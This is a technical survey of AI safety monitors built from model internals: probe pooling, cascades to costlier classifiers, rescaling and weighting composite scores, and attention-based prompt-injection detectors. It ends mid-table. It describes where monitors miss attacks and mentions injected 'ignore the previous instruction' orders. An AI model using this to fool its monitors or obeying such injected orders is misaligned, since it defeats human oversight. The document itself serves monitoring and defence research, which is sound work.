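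Probes of this kind still react to individual words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace many false alarms to a few high-scoring tokens, such as technical terms in a legitimate biology question. They replace the softmax with the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. During training they also penalise uneven scores to discourage spikes, but only in harmless exchanges, because real evidence of harm may be scattered.

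At a false positive rate of 1%, their probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier designs. Their component tests show smaller gains, measured in log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. On chemical-weapons prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, log-space AUROC rose from 78.9% with Anthropic's rule to 81.0% with the eight windows and 81.7% with the penalty added. The last two figures have standard deviations of more than two points. Two other models gained about two to three points with much less variation, so the improvement is probably real but modest. On general conversations of around 300 tokens, the gain was about one point or less.

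The eight-window rule also lets one token's extreme score fill all eight places, because the windows overlap and each token lies in 16 of them. A builder who wants separate pieces of evidence would do better to use windows that don't overlap.

### Asking a question first

Probing the last token worked badly for McKenzie and colleagues, but it can work well if the builder controls what comes before it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the text contained dangerous biological information, and probed the final token. This did about as well as their moving average. *Telling FIBS* describes a similar method for detecting deception, which adds a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prewritten answer. The added question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues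 put the extra computation at about 3% of the main model's, compared with 0.1% for a probe alone. They call these figures illustrative because the real ones are confidential.

### Averaging layers or using them together

The simplest way to deal with layers is to choose one, as McKenzie and colleagues did by testing candidates on held-out training data. A builder who wants to use several can train a separate probe on each of L layers and average the results, or train one probe on all of them together:

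averaged: p = (1/L) · Σ σ(wₗ·xₗ + bₗ)

joint: p = σ(Σ wₗ·xₗ + b)

Unlike an average of per-layer scores, a joint probe can use its weights on one layer to correct for what another layer contains. Suppose an early layer gives a number for how biological a text is, and a later layer gives that number plus another for how harmful the text is. A lecture with biology 4 and harm 0 gives readings of 4 and 4. A dangerous request with biology 2 and harm 2 gives readings of 2 and 4. Averaging the readings gives the lecture 4 and the request 3, which wrongly ranks the lecture as more harmful. A joint probe can learn to subtract the early reading from the later one, which gives 0 for the lecture and 2 for the request.

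Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and feed it to a probe. About 1.4% of the jailbreaks in their test set got past this probe, and more got past when the probe used fewer layers. Even with all layers, the probe needs less than a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with billions for a small separate classifier. The experiment doesn't test whether joining the layers works better than averaging over them.

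*Telling FIBS* comes closer to that comparison. It tests four kinds of probe, all using the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. LinearEnsemble averages six linear probes, and MLPEnsemble averages six small neural networks. EFC joins the layers at each token, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and pools their mean and their covariance, meaning how the numbers vary together across the text. The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between comparing tokens and comparing layers. The test was to spot the steps at which an AI agent pursued a hidden side task. These are the results for Kimi K3, a large open model:

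| Probe | Tokens used | Layers | Trained weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One | Averaged | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | One | Averaged | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | Final question and answer | Joint | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | Final question and answer | Joint | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

On the other larger models, all four were within 0.05 of each other. The gap on Kimi K3 is large, but the joint probes also use more tokens, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the layers. Probe size alone doesn't explain the gap, since MLPEnsemble has more weights than either joint probe and does worse. For most models, averaged linear probes seem like a sensible starting point, and a joint probe is worth trying if they don't perform well enough.

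Builders also have to decide which part of a layer to use. Most probes use the residual stream, the running vector that passes from one layer to the next. He et al. also tried the outputs that attention and the feed-forward network (MLP) each add to that vector. On chemical-weapons prompts, the MLP outputs raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points over the residual stream, several times the gain from their new pooling rule. In biology, the best choice differed between models, and the gains were 1.5 to 3.6 points.

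### What a bigger probe buys

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, measured how much a probe improves with extra capacity. Their probes pool the tokens within each layer and then pool the layers. They tested three versions on toxic prompts to a chatbot, using Llama 3.2 3B. F1 is high only if a detector catches most toxic prompts and raises few false alarms.

| Pooling over tokens and layers | Trained weights | F1, similar training data | F1, different training data |
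|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| One learned importance score per item | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

When the training and test data were similar, the first 100,000 weights added seven points and the next 35 million added four. The largest probe's advantage was greater when the training data came from elsewhere, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised its training set. More weights still don't protect a probe against every change in the data. The attention probe, for example, had an 88% miss rate on Google's long prompts.

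Larger probes also need enough training data. When data was scarce, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from the plain mean. Examples from the target setting can help more than a better probe design. In a post about the same work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from that setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. The differences between their best pooling rules were much smaller.

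Higher-capacity reductions make it harder for reviewers to see why a transcript was flagged. With a mean of linear scores, each token contributes its score divided by the number of tokens, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such scores to colour the text as a heat map. A windowed maximum identifies one passage. Attention pooling gives each token both a score and a weight, and a token with a high score can receive little weight. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scored as strongly high-stakes, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe missed the case.

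EFC's covariance terms describe how activations vary together across many tokens, so there is no exact way to divide the score among individual words. The axial probe's score is no easier to trace, because the probe mixes tokens and layers through four blocks of attention. A reviewer can still edit the text and score it again to see which words matter. McKenzie and colleagues tried this on a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", which their probe scored as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency". This works with any probe, but it takes time for every flag. If people will be reviewing the flags, a gain of a few hundredths in AUROC may not justify giving up a score that can be traced to a passage.

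### Passing cases to a stronger classifier

A cheap probe doesn't have to make the final decision. In a cascade, it scores everything and passes some cases to a more accurate and expensive classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = probe cost + f × classifier cost

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the probe passes on. They leave out harmful traffic because it is rare. With a probe at 0.1% of the main model's cost, a classifier at 100% and f = 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, the best cascades cut costs more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy.

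Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their production version on a month of live traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score for those exchanges weighted the raw scores from the probe and the classifier almost equally. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about 40 times less compute than running an earlier classifier on every exchange. People paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Mixing the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreaks, the results of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

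Developers differ on which cases to pass on. Anthropic's system passes on everything above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. They accept the probe's answer when its score is above the higher threshold or below the lower one, and send the remaining cases to a language model. Their cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars overlap. McKenzie and colleagues pass on the cases closest to the median score. That suits their test sets, in which half the conversations are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the median case is almost certainly harmless, so the same rule would use most of the budget on innocent users.

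A harmful case that the probe passes as safe never reaches the classifier. If the probe catches 90% of attacks and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and a better classifier can't raise that above 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find the weaker first stage easier to fool. The probe in a cascade should therefore miss very few attacks, even if it raises many false alarms, and this changes which pooling rule is best. On Google's long prompts, the linear moving-average probe would send about 14% of harmless prompts to the classifier and miss fewer than 2% of attacks, while using the mean would miss 99% of attacks.

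## Putting different signals on one scale

After pooling, each signal has one number per transcript, but head scores, raw probe scores and feature coefficients still have different units. Even two signals with the same range may not be comparable. An attention share of 0.4 may be ordinary for one head, while a deception probe score of 0.4 may be higher than the scores of almost all honest replies.

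The OECD handbook says indicators that already share a unit, such as the percentages of firms that use various technologies, need not be rescaled, because rescaling would lose the percentages' meaning. Similarly, the share of transcripts that each detector flags needs no rescaling, provided the detectors have similar error rates. Most other internal signals need rescaling.

### Seven methods

In this table, x is the value to rescale, and the reference cases are the transcripts or models whose values set the scale.

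| Method | Formula | Assumption | Failure | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation of the reference cases | The reference cases show what is normal | The wrong reference cases mislabel whole groups | Detectors, and indices with a fixed reference |
| Min-max, observed | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) among the cases compared | The extremes seen so far are the real ends of the scale | One new case changes everyone's score | One-off comparisons |
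| Min-max, fixed | (x − L) / (U − L), with L and U set in advance | Somebody can justify L and U | Arbitrary limits give arbitrary scores | Indices |
| Percentile rank | Share of reference cases at or below x | The reference cases resemble the ones to score | All values above the highest reference case get the same score | Detectors |
| Rank | Position of x among the cases compared | Only the order matters | Large and small gaps look alike | One-off comparisons |
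| Calibrated probability | P(harmful given x) | Harm is as common in use as in the labelled data | Overstates the risk where harm is rarer | Detectors |
| Log-likelihood ratio | ln [P(x given harmful) / P(x given harmless)] | There are enough labelled cases of both kinds | Adding related signals counts the same evidence twice | Detectors |

Extreme values distort several of these scaling methods. Suppose a feature's highest activations on five transcripts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Min-max scaling gives 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1, so the first four become almost identical. Z-scores give −0.54, −0.51, −0.49, −0.46 and 2.00, which still leaves the first four close together. Taking ln(1 + x) before min-max scaling gives 0, 0.10, 0.18, 0.23 and 1, which spreads the first four further apart.

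The OECD handbook describes another remedy for extreme values, used in the Environmental Sustainability Index. Any value below the 2.5th percentile is raised to it, and any value above the 97.5th is lowered to it. This works well for measurement errors. In a safety score, though, the transcript with the extreme value may be the one that matters most, so someone should read it before trimming the value.

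Ranks and percentiles aren't sensitive to outliers, but they lose the size of the gaps between values. Grouping percentiles into bands loses even more information. In the handbook's data on mean years of schooling, banding gives Finland (10.0 years) and Sweden (11.4) 60 points each, while Canada (11.6) gets 80.

Dividing every value by the best one works only if zero means "none". In the handbook's example, which combines temperature and humidity, one country's composite rises slightly from one year to the next when temperature is in Celsius, but falls slightly when the same data are in Fahrenheit. A probe's raw score has the same problem, because the constant b in its formula shifts the zero point.

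### Turning scores into evidence

A detector's builder can use labelled transcripts to convert a score into the probability that a transcript is harmful. A common method fits p = σ(a·s + c), where s is the probe's raw score, to labelled transcripts not used to train the probe. If the result is calibrated, about 30% of the transcripts with p = 0.3 are harmful. A probe's own output also lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't necessarily calibrated.

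Calibrated probabilities stay accurate only if harmful cases are as common in use as they were in the labelled data. Suppose half of the labelled transcripts are harmful, and a new transcript gets p = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Because the two classes were equally common, these odds mean that a harmful transcript is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. If only one transcript in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

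The likelihood ratio of 9 stays the same when the share of harmful cases changes, as long as harmful and harmless transcripts themselves look the same as before. This makes it a convenient common unit for very different signals. If the signals are independent within the harmful cases and within the harmless ones, their logarithms simply add up:

ln(final odds) = ln(starting odds) + LLR₁ + LLR₂ + …

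If three deception probes each have a ratio of 9, multiplying the ratios raises the odds by a factor of 729 and the probability in the example to 42%. If the three probes are duplicates, the correct probability is still 0.9%. A builder should therefore merge the probes in a block before computing one ratio for the block.

Small samples can also make the estimated ratio unreliable. If 5% of harmful transcripts reach some score and none of 1,000 harmless ones do, the estimate is infinite. It is more sensible to cap it at 50, which is what the ratio would be if one harmless transcript had reached that score.

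An index has no labelled models to learn from, so it can't use these two methods directly. It can still estimate the harmful share of a model's transcripts by averaging their calibrated probabilities. If the true share is much higher or lower than the share in the calibration data, the estimate will be too close to the calibration share.

### How a third model reverses the other two

This example uses models A and B again and adds a new model C, unrelated to the C in the example on duplicate signals. Higher values are more worrying.

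| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Evaluation-awareness feature | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Attention-head score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reward-hacking probe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Mean, min-max over A and B** | **0.25** | **0.75** | – |
| **Mean, min-max over A, B and C** | **0.25** | **0.237** | **0.75** |
| **Mean, fixed limits of 0 and 1** | **0.35** | **0.40** | **0.775** |

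With only two models, min-max scaling gives one of them 0 and the other 1 on every signal, however close they are. A gets three zeros and a one, so it looks much safer than B. Adding C stretches the first three scales. B's 0.40 on the deception probe scored 1 before, but now scores (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.375. On the next two signals, B drops from 1 to 0.286. The reward-hacking scale still runs from 0.40 to 0.90, so A still scores 1 on it. B now looks slightly safer than A, though neither model has changed.

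Z-scores computed over the observed models are less fragile here but have the same weakness. Adding C shrinks A's lead over B from 1.00 to 0.04, and adding a second model identical to C puts B ahead.

Fixed limits prevent this, because each model's score depends only on its own readings. But the choice of limits can also reverse a ranking. If the builder sets the upper limit for reward hacking at 0.6 instead of 1, A's reading becomes 1.5 and B's becomes 0.67, which makes the means 0.50 for A and 0.47 for B. Capping readings at 1 lowers A's mean to 0.375, below B's again. The limits need a basis that someone can check. For example, L could be the average reading on honest transcripts and U the average on transcripts of deliberate deception.

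### A published risk report

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a report in which scores depend on the set of models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and uses their visible behaviour, not internal signals. It rescales each benchmark result with this formula:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

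The lowest and highest scores are those of the models in the report. A model's capability score for cyber risk gives equal weight to its average on general benchmarks, such as coding and mathematics, and its average on tests of security knowledge. Its safety score is 1 minus the share of hacking challenges it solves in the CyBench benchmark, so the score always falls between 0 and 1.

Shanghai AI Lab then compares the two and finds negligible risk in models with capability scores below 0.4 and a clear escalation above 0.8. These thresholds depend on which models the lab tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a capability score of about 0.83, based on the published results. Adding one hypothetical model with full marks on every benchmark would lower that score to about 0.61, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash would still solve the same 20% of the hacking challenges.

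Removing a weak model can also change the other models' normalised scores. On SecBench, one of the security tests, Mistral Small has the lowest result (76.2%) and GPT-4o the next lowest (81.4%). GPT-4o's normalised score is 0.33, but it would be 0 without Mistral Small.

The 2025 thresholds can't simply carry over to later models. In version 1.5 of the same report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test 13 models, none of which were in the 2025 set, and include no section on composite scoring. Even if they had used the old formula, 0.8 would mean something different for this new set of models.

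Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 avoid the problem. Each is the share of transcripts that score above a fixed threshold, so adding a model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' shares.

### Ranks and Arrow's theorem

Builders who don't trust the size of their readings sometimes rank the models on each signal and average the ranks. With 1 as the safest rank, A averages 1.25 and B averages 1.75. Adding three models that each score 0.90 on the first three signals and 0.60 on reward hacking moves A from second to fifth on reward hacking, which raises its average to 2.00. B's average stays at 1.75, so B now ranks as safer than A.

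Removing the lowest-scoring case can also reverse the order of the others. The OECD handbook gives an example by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which seven indicators rank four countries. A country gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the last country is removed and the others get two points for each first place and one for each second, their totals become 6, 7 and 8, reversing their order.

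A statistically significant ranking can still reverse when the set of competitors changes. Jing and Liu (2024), in *Absolute Ranking*, construct a case with 500 test problems in which algorithm B has a better average rank than algorithm A when there is one other competitor, but a worse one in a field of 100 algorithms. Both results are statistically significant. They propose ranking each algorithm against a sample that represents all possible algorithms, so that a few new entrants make no difference. The equivalent for internal signals is a percentile rank against a fixed set of transcripts.

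All these examples violate a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of A and B to depend only on how the signals compare A with B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this principle conflicts with other reasonable demands. For at least three models and two signals, no rule for turning separate rankings into an overall one can do all of the following:

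- accept every possible combination of rankings
- always produce a consistent overall ranking
- put A above B whenever every signal does
- avoid letting one signal always decide
- satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives

Averaging ranks gives up the last of these. Majority voting between each pair of models keeps it but may fail to produce a ranking at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show this with three language models on a test of formal logic:

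| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Output in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and output. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so a majority vote across the measures produces no winner.

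Both failures are common in real benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three metrics in the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and found such cycles in 51 of them. When they ranked models by average rank, adding one model to a group of 15 reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

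They avoid the problem by dropping the first requirement, since metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They give three conditions under which majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- Single-peaked: the models fit on one line, such as from small to large, and each metric has a favourite point on it and ranks models lower the further they are from that point.
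- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts the same two groups apart, with one entirely above the other.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The results depend heavily on what the metrics measure. With three measures of accuracy, 99.98% of the cases were single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% were single-peaked, though majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 81%. Several probes for one kind of deception will probably behave like the accuracy measures, while signals for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness are less likely to agree with each other.

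If majority voting gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. Of 80 machine-learning datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner.

Majority voting ranks A above B by three signals to one, and adding C can't change that. But the result would be the same if A's reward-hacking score were 0.41 instead of 0.90, which is a serious drawback for a safety score. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An average of readings between fixed limits also uses the size of each reading, so it can satisfy independence and still produce a consistent ranking.

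### Choosing the reference data

Z-scores and percentile ranks depend on what the builder counts as normal. If a monitor uses the highest token score in each transcript and its builder sets the scale on short chats, long transcripts will look worse simply because they contain more tokens. For example, if each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, about 18% of 200-token chats will contain at least one, as will nearly all 10,000-token agent transcripts.

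In an invented example, harmless chats have an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmless agent transcripts have an average of 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the monitor calculates z-scores using the chat average and standard deviation, an average harmless agent transcript has a z-score of (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 3.2. A monitor that flags every z-score above 3 will flag about half of all harmless agent transcripts.

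Mixing the two kinds in one reference set causes the opposite error. With equal numbers of each, the mean score is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.11. A chat that scores 0.40 is four standard deviations above the mean for normal chats, but its z-score on the mixed scale is 1.1, so the monitor misses it.

A detector therefore needs a separate reference set for each kind of transcript. People should check that the transcripts in each set are harmless. If a model often cheats on agent tasks, an unchecked sample of its agent transcripts will make cheating look normal.

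An index needs a common reference for all the models it compares. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, measured how closely features linked to harmful replies align with features that identify the language of the prompt. They report both raw alignment and z-scores. In the last third of the layers, raw alignment was higher in Qwen2.5 7B (0.345) than in Llama 3.1 8B (0.296), but the z-score was higher in Llama (0.60) than in Qwen (0.54). Each z-score compares the late layers with the other layers of the same model. The z-scores therefore help find where in a model the alignment is unusually strong, but they can't show which model has more of it.

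A reference that moves with each release can hide a steady rise. In this invented series, the average deception reading goes up by 0.05 per release, and the standard deviation across transcripts is always 0.10:

| Release | Average reading | Z-score against itself | Z-score against the previous release | Z-score against release 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
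| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If the developer investigates any z-score above 1, only the comparison with release 1 triggers an investigation, at release 4. The z-scores in the other two columns never exceed 1, even though the average reading has tripled by release 5.

Country indices face the same problem. da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend either fixed limits or limits taken from several years of pooled data. The OECD handbook warns that adding a year to pooled data can change the lowest or highest value, and the builder then has to recalculate all the earlier scores. Taking the limits from a fixed starting year avoids that, but later values can go above 1. A safety index should show those values uncapped, because capping them at 1 would make a model that keeps getting worse look stable.

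## Choosing weights and checking what they do

Once the signals share a scale, the builder has to decide how much each one counts. Most composite scores are weighted averages:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is a scaled signal, wᵢ is its nominal weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights determine how much one signal must fall to offset a rise in another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. If reward hacking has a weight of 0.50 and deception 0.25, a fall of 0.20 in deception cancels a rise of 0.10 in reward hacking.

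### How much one weight can matter

Model A from the earlier example averages 0.167 on the three signals other than reward hacking, where it scores 0.90. Model B scores 0.40 on everything. Let w be the weight of the reward-hacking probe, with the other three signals sharing the rest equally:

score of A = 0.167 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w

score of B = 0.40

The two scores are equal when the reward-hacking weight w is 0.318, and above that A stops looking safer. For any two models, the weight at which their scores are equal is one model's lead on the other signals, divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit on reward hacking. Here that is 0.233 / (0.233 + 0.50).

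Suppose three experts each divide 100 points among the four signals and give reward hacking 25, 30 and 40. The average is 31.7 points, and A scores 0.399, just below B. If the third expert had said 41 instead of 40, a difference few experts could defend, the average would be 32 and A would score 0.401.

Dropping a signal from the score also changes the weights of the others. If the builder reports evaluation awareness separately and weights the remaining three signals equally, the reward-hacking weight rises from 0.25 to 0.333. Both models then score exactly 0.40.

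A tipping point is easy to calculate and worth publishing next to any comparison. A reader who thinks reward hacking deserves a weight of 0.40 can then see that the verdict depends on that choice. However, a tipping point covers only one weight, and varying all of them at once takes a simulation.

### Four ways to choose weights

| Method | What it optimises | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nothing | Some signals are duplicates, carry no information or point the wrong way |
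| Expert weights | Agreement with the experts' priorities | Experts think of importance, but the formula uses exchange rates |
| Principal components | How much of the signals' variation the score captures | The most serious danger shows up in a signal unlike the others |
| Weights fitted to labels | Separation of labelled harmful and harmless cases | New cases differ from the labelled ones |

Most country indices use equal weights. The OECD handbook warns that this can hide a lack of evidence or of agreement on anything better. Equal weights are also a judgement, because they count a rise of 0.1 in evaluation awareness as just as bad as a rise of 0.1 in deception. Their big advantage is that the builder has no weights to estimate and so can't overfit them.

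The three experts above used a method called budget allocation. According to the handbook, it works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people find it too hard to divide points among more. It can therefore handle a dozen probes and features, but not a thousand attention heads. Since the weights will act as exchange rates, it makes sense to ask experts for those rates directly, for example by asking how far deception would have to fall to make up for a rise of 0.1 in reward hacking. An expert who answers that no fall would be enough is rejecting the use of a weighted average.

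Builders sometimes give more weight to the indicators with the most reliable data. The handbook objects that this favours whatever is easy to measure. In a safety score, deception could count for more than reward hacking just because the team had a better probe for deception.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of signals that varies most from case to case. For the earlier correlation matrix of three deception probes and one reward-hacking probe, the first principal component gives each deception probe about 32% of the weight and the reward-hacking probe about 5%. The reward-hacking probe gets so little weight because it doesn't move with the other signals, regardless of how dangerous reward hacking is.

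The handbook describes these weights as a correction for overlap between indicators, not a measure of importance. In this case they don't even correct the overlap. A fuller version of the method keeps several components and weights each by the variation it explains. Here that gives deception about three quarters of the total weight, the same share it would get if every probe counted equally. The weights also depend on how the components are extracted. In the handbook's technology index, the university indicator gets 16% of the weight under one extraction method and 2% under another.

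Logistic regression, the method behind the linear probes described earlier, can also fit the weights of a composite score to labelled transcripts. The weights then reflect how common each danger is among the labels. If 950 of the harmful transcripts involve deception and 50 involve reward hacking, the fit will mostly improve detection of deception, even if the developer considers reward hacking worse. The developer can correct this by making each reward-hacking transcript count for more in the fit, but must again judge how much more.

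### Nominal and effective weight

The weights in the formula may differ greatly from the influence that the signals have on the result. Take two independent signals with equal weights, one with a standard deviation of 0.02 across transcripts and the other with 0.20. Each adds the square of its weight times its variance to the variance of the score:

first signal: 0.5² × 0.02² = 0.0001

second signal: 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.0100

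The first signal accounts for 1% of the variance and the second for 99%, so the score is practically a copy of the second signal, even though the formula appears to weight them equally. Giving them equal influence would require weights of about 0.91 and 0.09. Converting both signals to z-scores first would have the same effect.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a measure of influence that also works for correlated signals:

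Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

Here y is the composite score and V is variance. Sᵢ is calculated by averaging the score at each value of signal i, then dividing the variance of those averages by the score's total variance. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if signal i were held constant. When the relationship between the signal and the score is linear, Sᵢ is their squared correlation. For independent signals, Sᵢ gives the shares in the example above.

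An older definition of effective weight divides the covariance between wᵢxᵢ and the score by the score's variance. The results always add up to 1, but some can be negative, which makes them awkward to interpret as shares. Sᵢ is never negative, but with correlated signals the values can add up to more than 1, because holding one signal constant also reduces the variation in the others.

Even after standardisation, equally weighted signals can have unequal influence on the score if some of them are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either. S is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that the formula undervalues research.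 Similarly, two correlated deception probes would each influence a safety score more than a reward-hacking probe unrelated to either.

They then measured influence in real indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, had these weights:

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Variance removed by holding it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
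| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 84% |

School enrolment has a third of the nominal weight of life expectancy but about the same influence, because the four indicators are strongly correlated and rank countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 version, three equally weighted dimensions had nearly equal influence.

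University rankings matched their stated weights less well. In the 2008 Times Higher Education Supplement ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20%, but its share was 9% when the six values of S are scaled to add up to 100%. Recruiters' opinions had a nominal weight of 10% and a share of about 24%. In the Shanghai ranking of the same year, the nominal weights were 10% or 20%, but the shares all fell between 14% and 19%.

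The largest mismatch between nominal weight and influence was in the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its five parts had the same nominal weight of 2/7, but holding one constant would remove about two thirds of the index's variance, while holding the other constant would remove less than a tenth. The difference arises because some parts of the index tend to fall when others rise.

Changing the weights often can't repair such a mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues took five indices built as weighted averages and calculated the weights that would give each indicator its stated importance. In four of the five, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a better result on that indicator would lower the overall score. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights, and those weights were 0.16 and 0.41 for the two parts that were supposed to matter equally.

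A low effective weight can be acceptable in a safety score. Suppose a probe reads 1 on one transcript in 1,000 and 0 on all the others. If it is averaged with an independent signal whose standard deviation is 0.20, it supplies only 2.4% of the score's variance. But it adds 0.5 to the score on the one transcript where it reads 1, which is probably what the builder wants. Variance describes what moves the score on ordinary cases, so it is most useful for checking a detector on harmless transcripts. There, the signal that supplies most of the variance will also cause most of the false alarms.

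### Equal and fitted weights on attention heads

Two prompt injection detectors allow an unusually direct comparison of weighting methods. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. The attack is indirect if the text reaches the model during a task, for example in an email or web page that an AI agent opens for its user.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that some heads shift their attention away from the user's instruction when an attack is present. Their detector uses each head's score for the instruction, starting from the last token of the prompt. The published code, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe it, computes a ratio for each head h:

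Fₕ = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

The data is everything that the model is supposed to work on, including any hidden attack. To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attack version of each by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head only if its average focus on clean text exceeded its average under attack by more than four times the sum of the two standard deviations. The m heads that pass get equal weights:

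Attention Tracker score = (1/m) · Σ Fₕ over the selected heads

A low score indicates an attack. On two collections of short prompts, the score had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for five models. Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work across datasets.

Kawasaki and Lee kept the head scores but replaced the equal weights. Their method, AttnDA, is a form of linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It uses every head and weights each by how well it separates attacks from clean text:

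AttnDA score = Σ wₕFₕ over all heads

wₕ = (mean under attack − mean on clean text) / [(1 − ε) · (variance under attack + variance on clean text) + ε]

The constant ε stops the weight from becoming enormous when a head hardly varies. A high score indicates an attack. These three invented heads, with ε set to zero, illustrate the difference:

| Head | Mean focus, clean | Mean focus, attack | Standard deviation in each group | Attention Tracker | AttnDA weight |
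|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | Kept | −250 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Dropped | −10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.02 | Dropped | +50 |

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Head 2 shifts as far as head 1 but is noisier, so its weight is one twenty-fifth as large. Head 3's attention to the instruction increases during an attack. AttnDA can use this increase, while Attention Tracker drops any head that shifts in this direction.

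Kawasaki and Lee tested both methods on five models and four datasets. The deepset collection contains single short prompts. AgentDojo simulates agents that do banking and office tasks, with attacks buried in the output of their tools, and InjecAgent also tests agents with tools. LLMail-Inject consists of attacks on an email assistant, to which they added clean versions of the same emails that a language model had written. These are the average AUROCs when the training and test cases came from the same dataset:

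| Dataset | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
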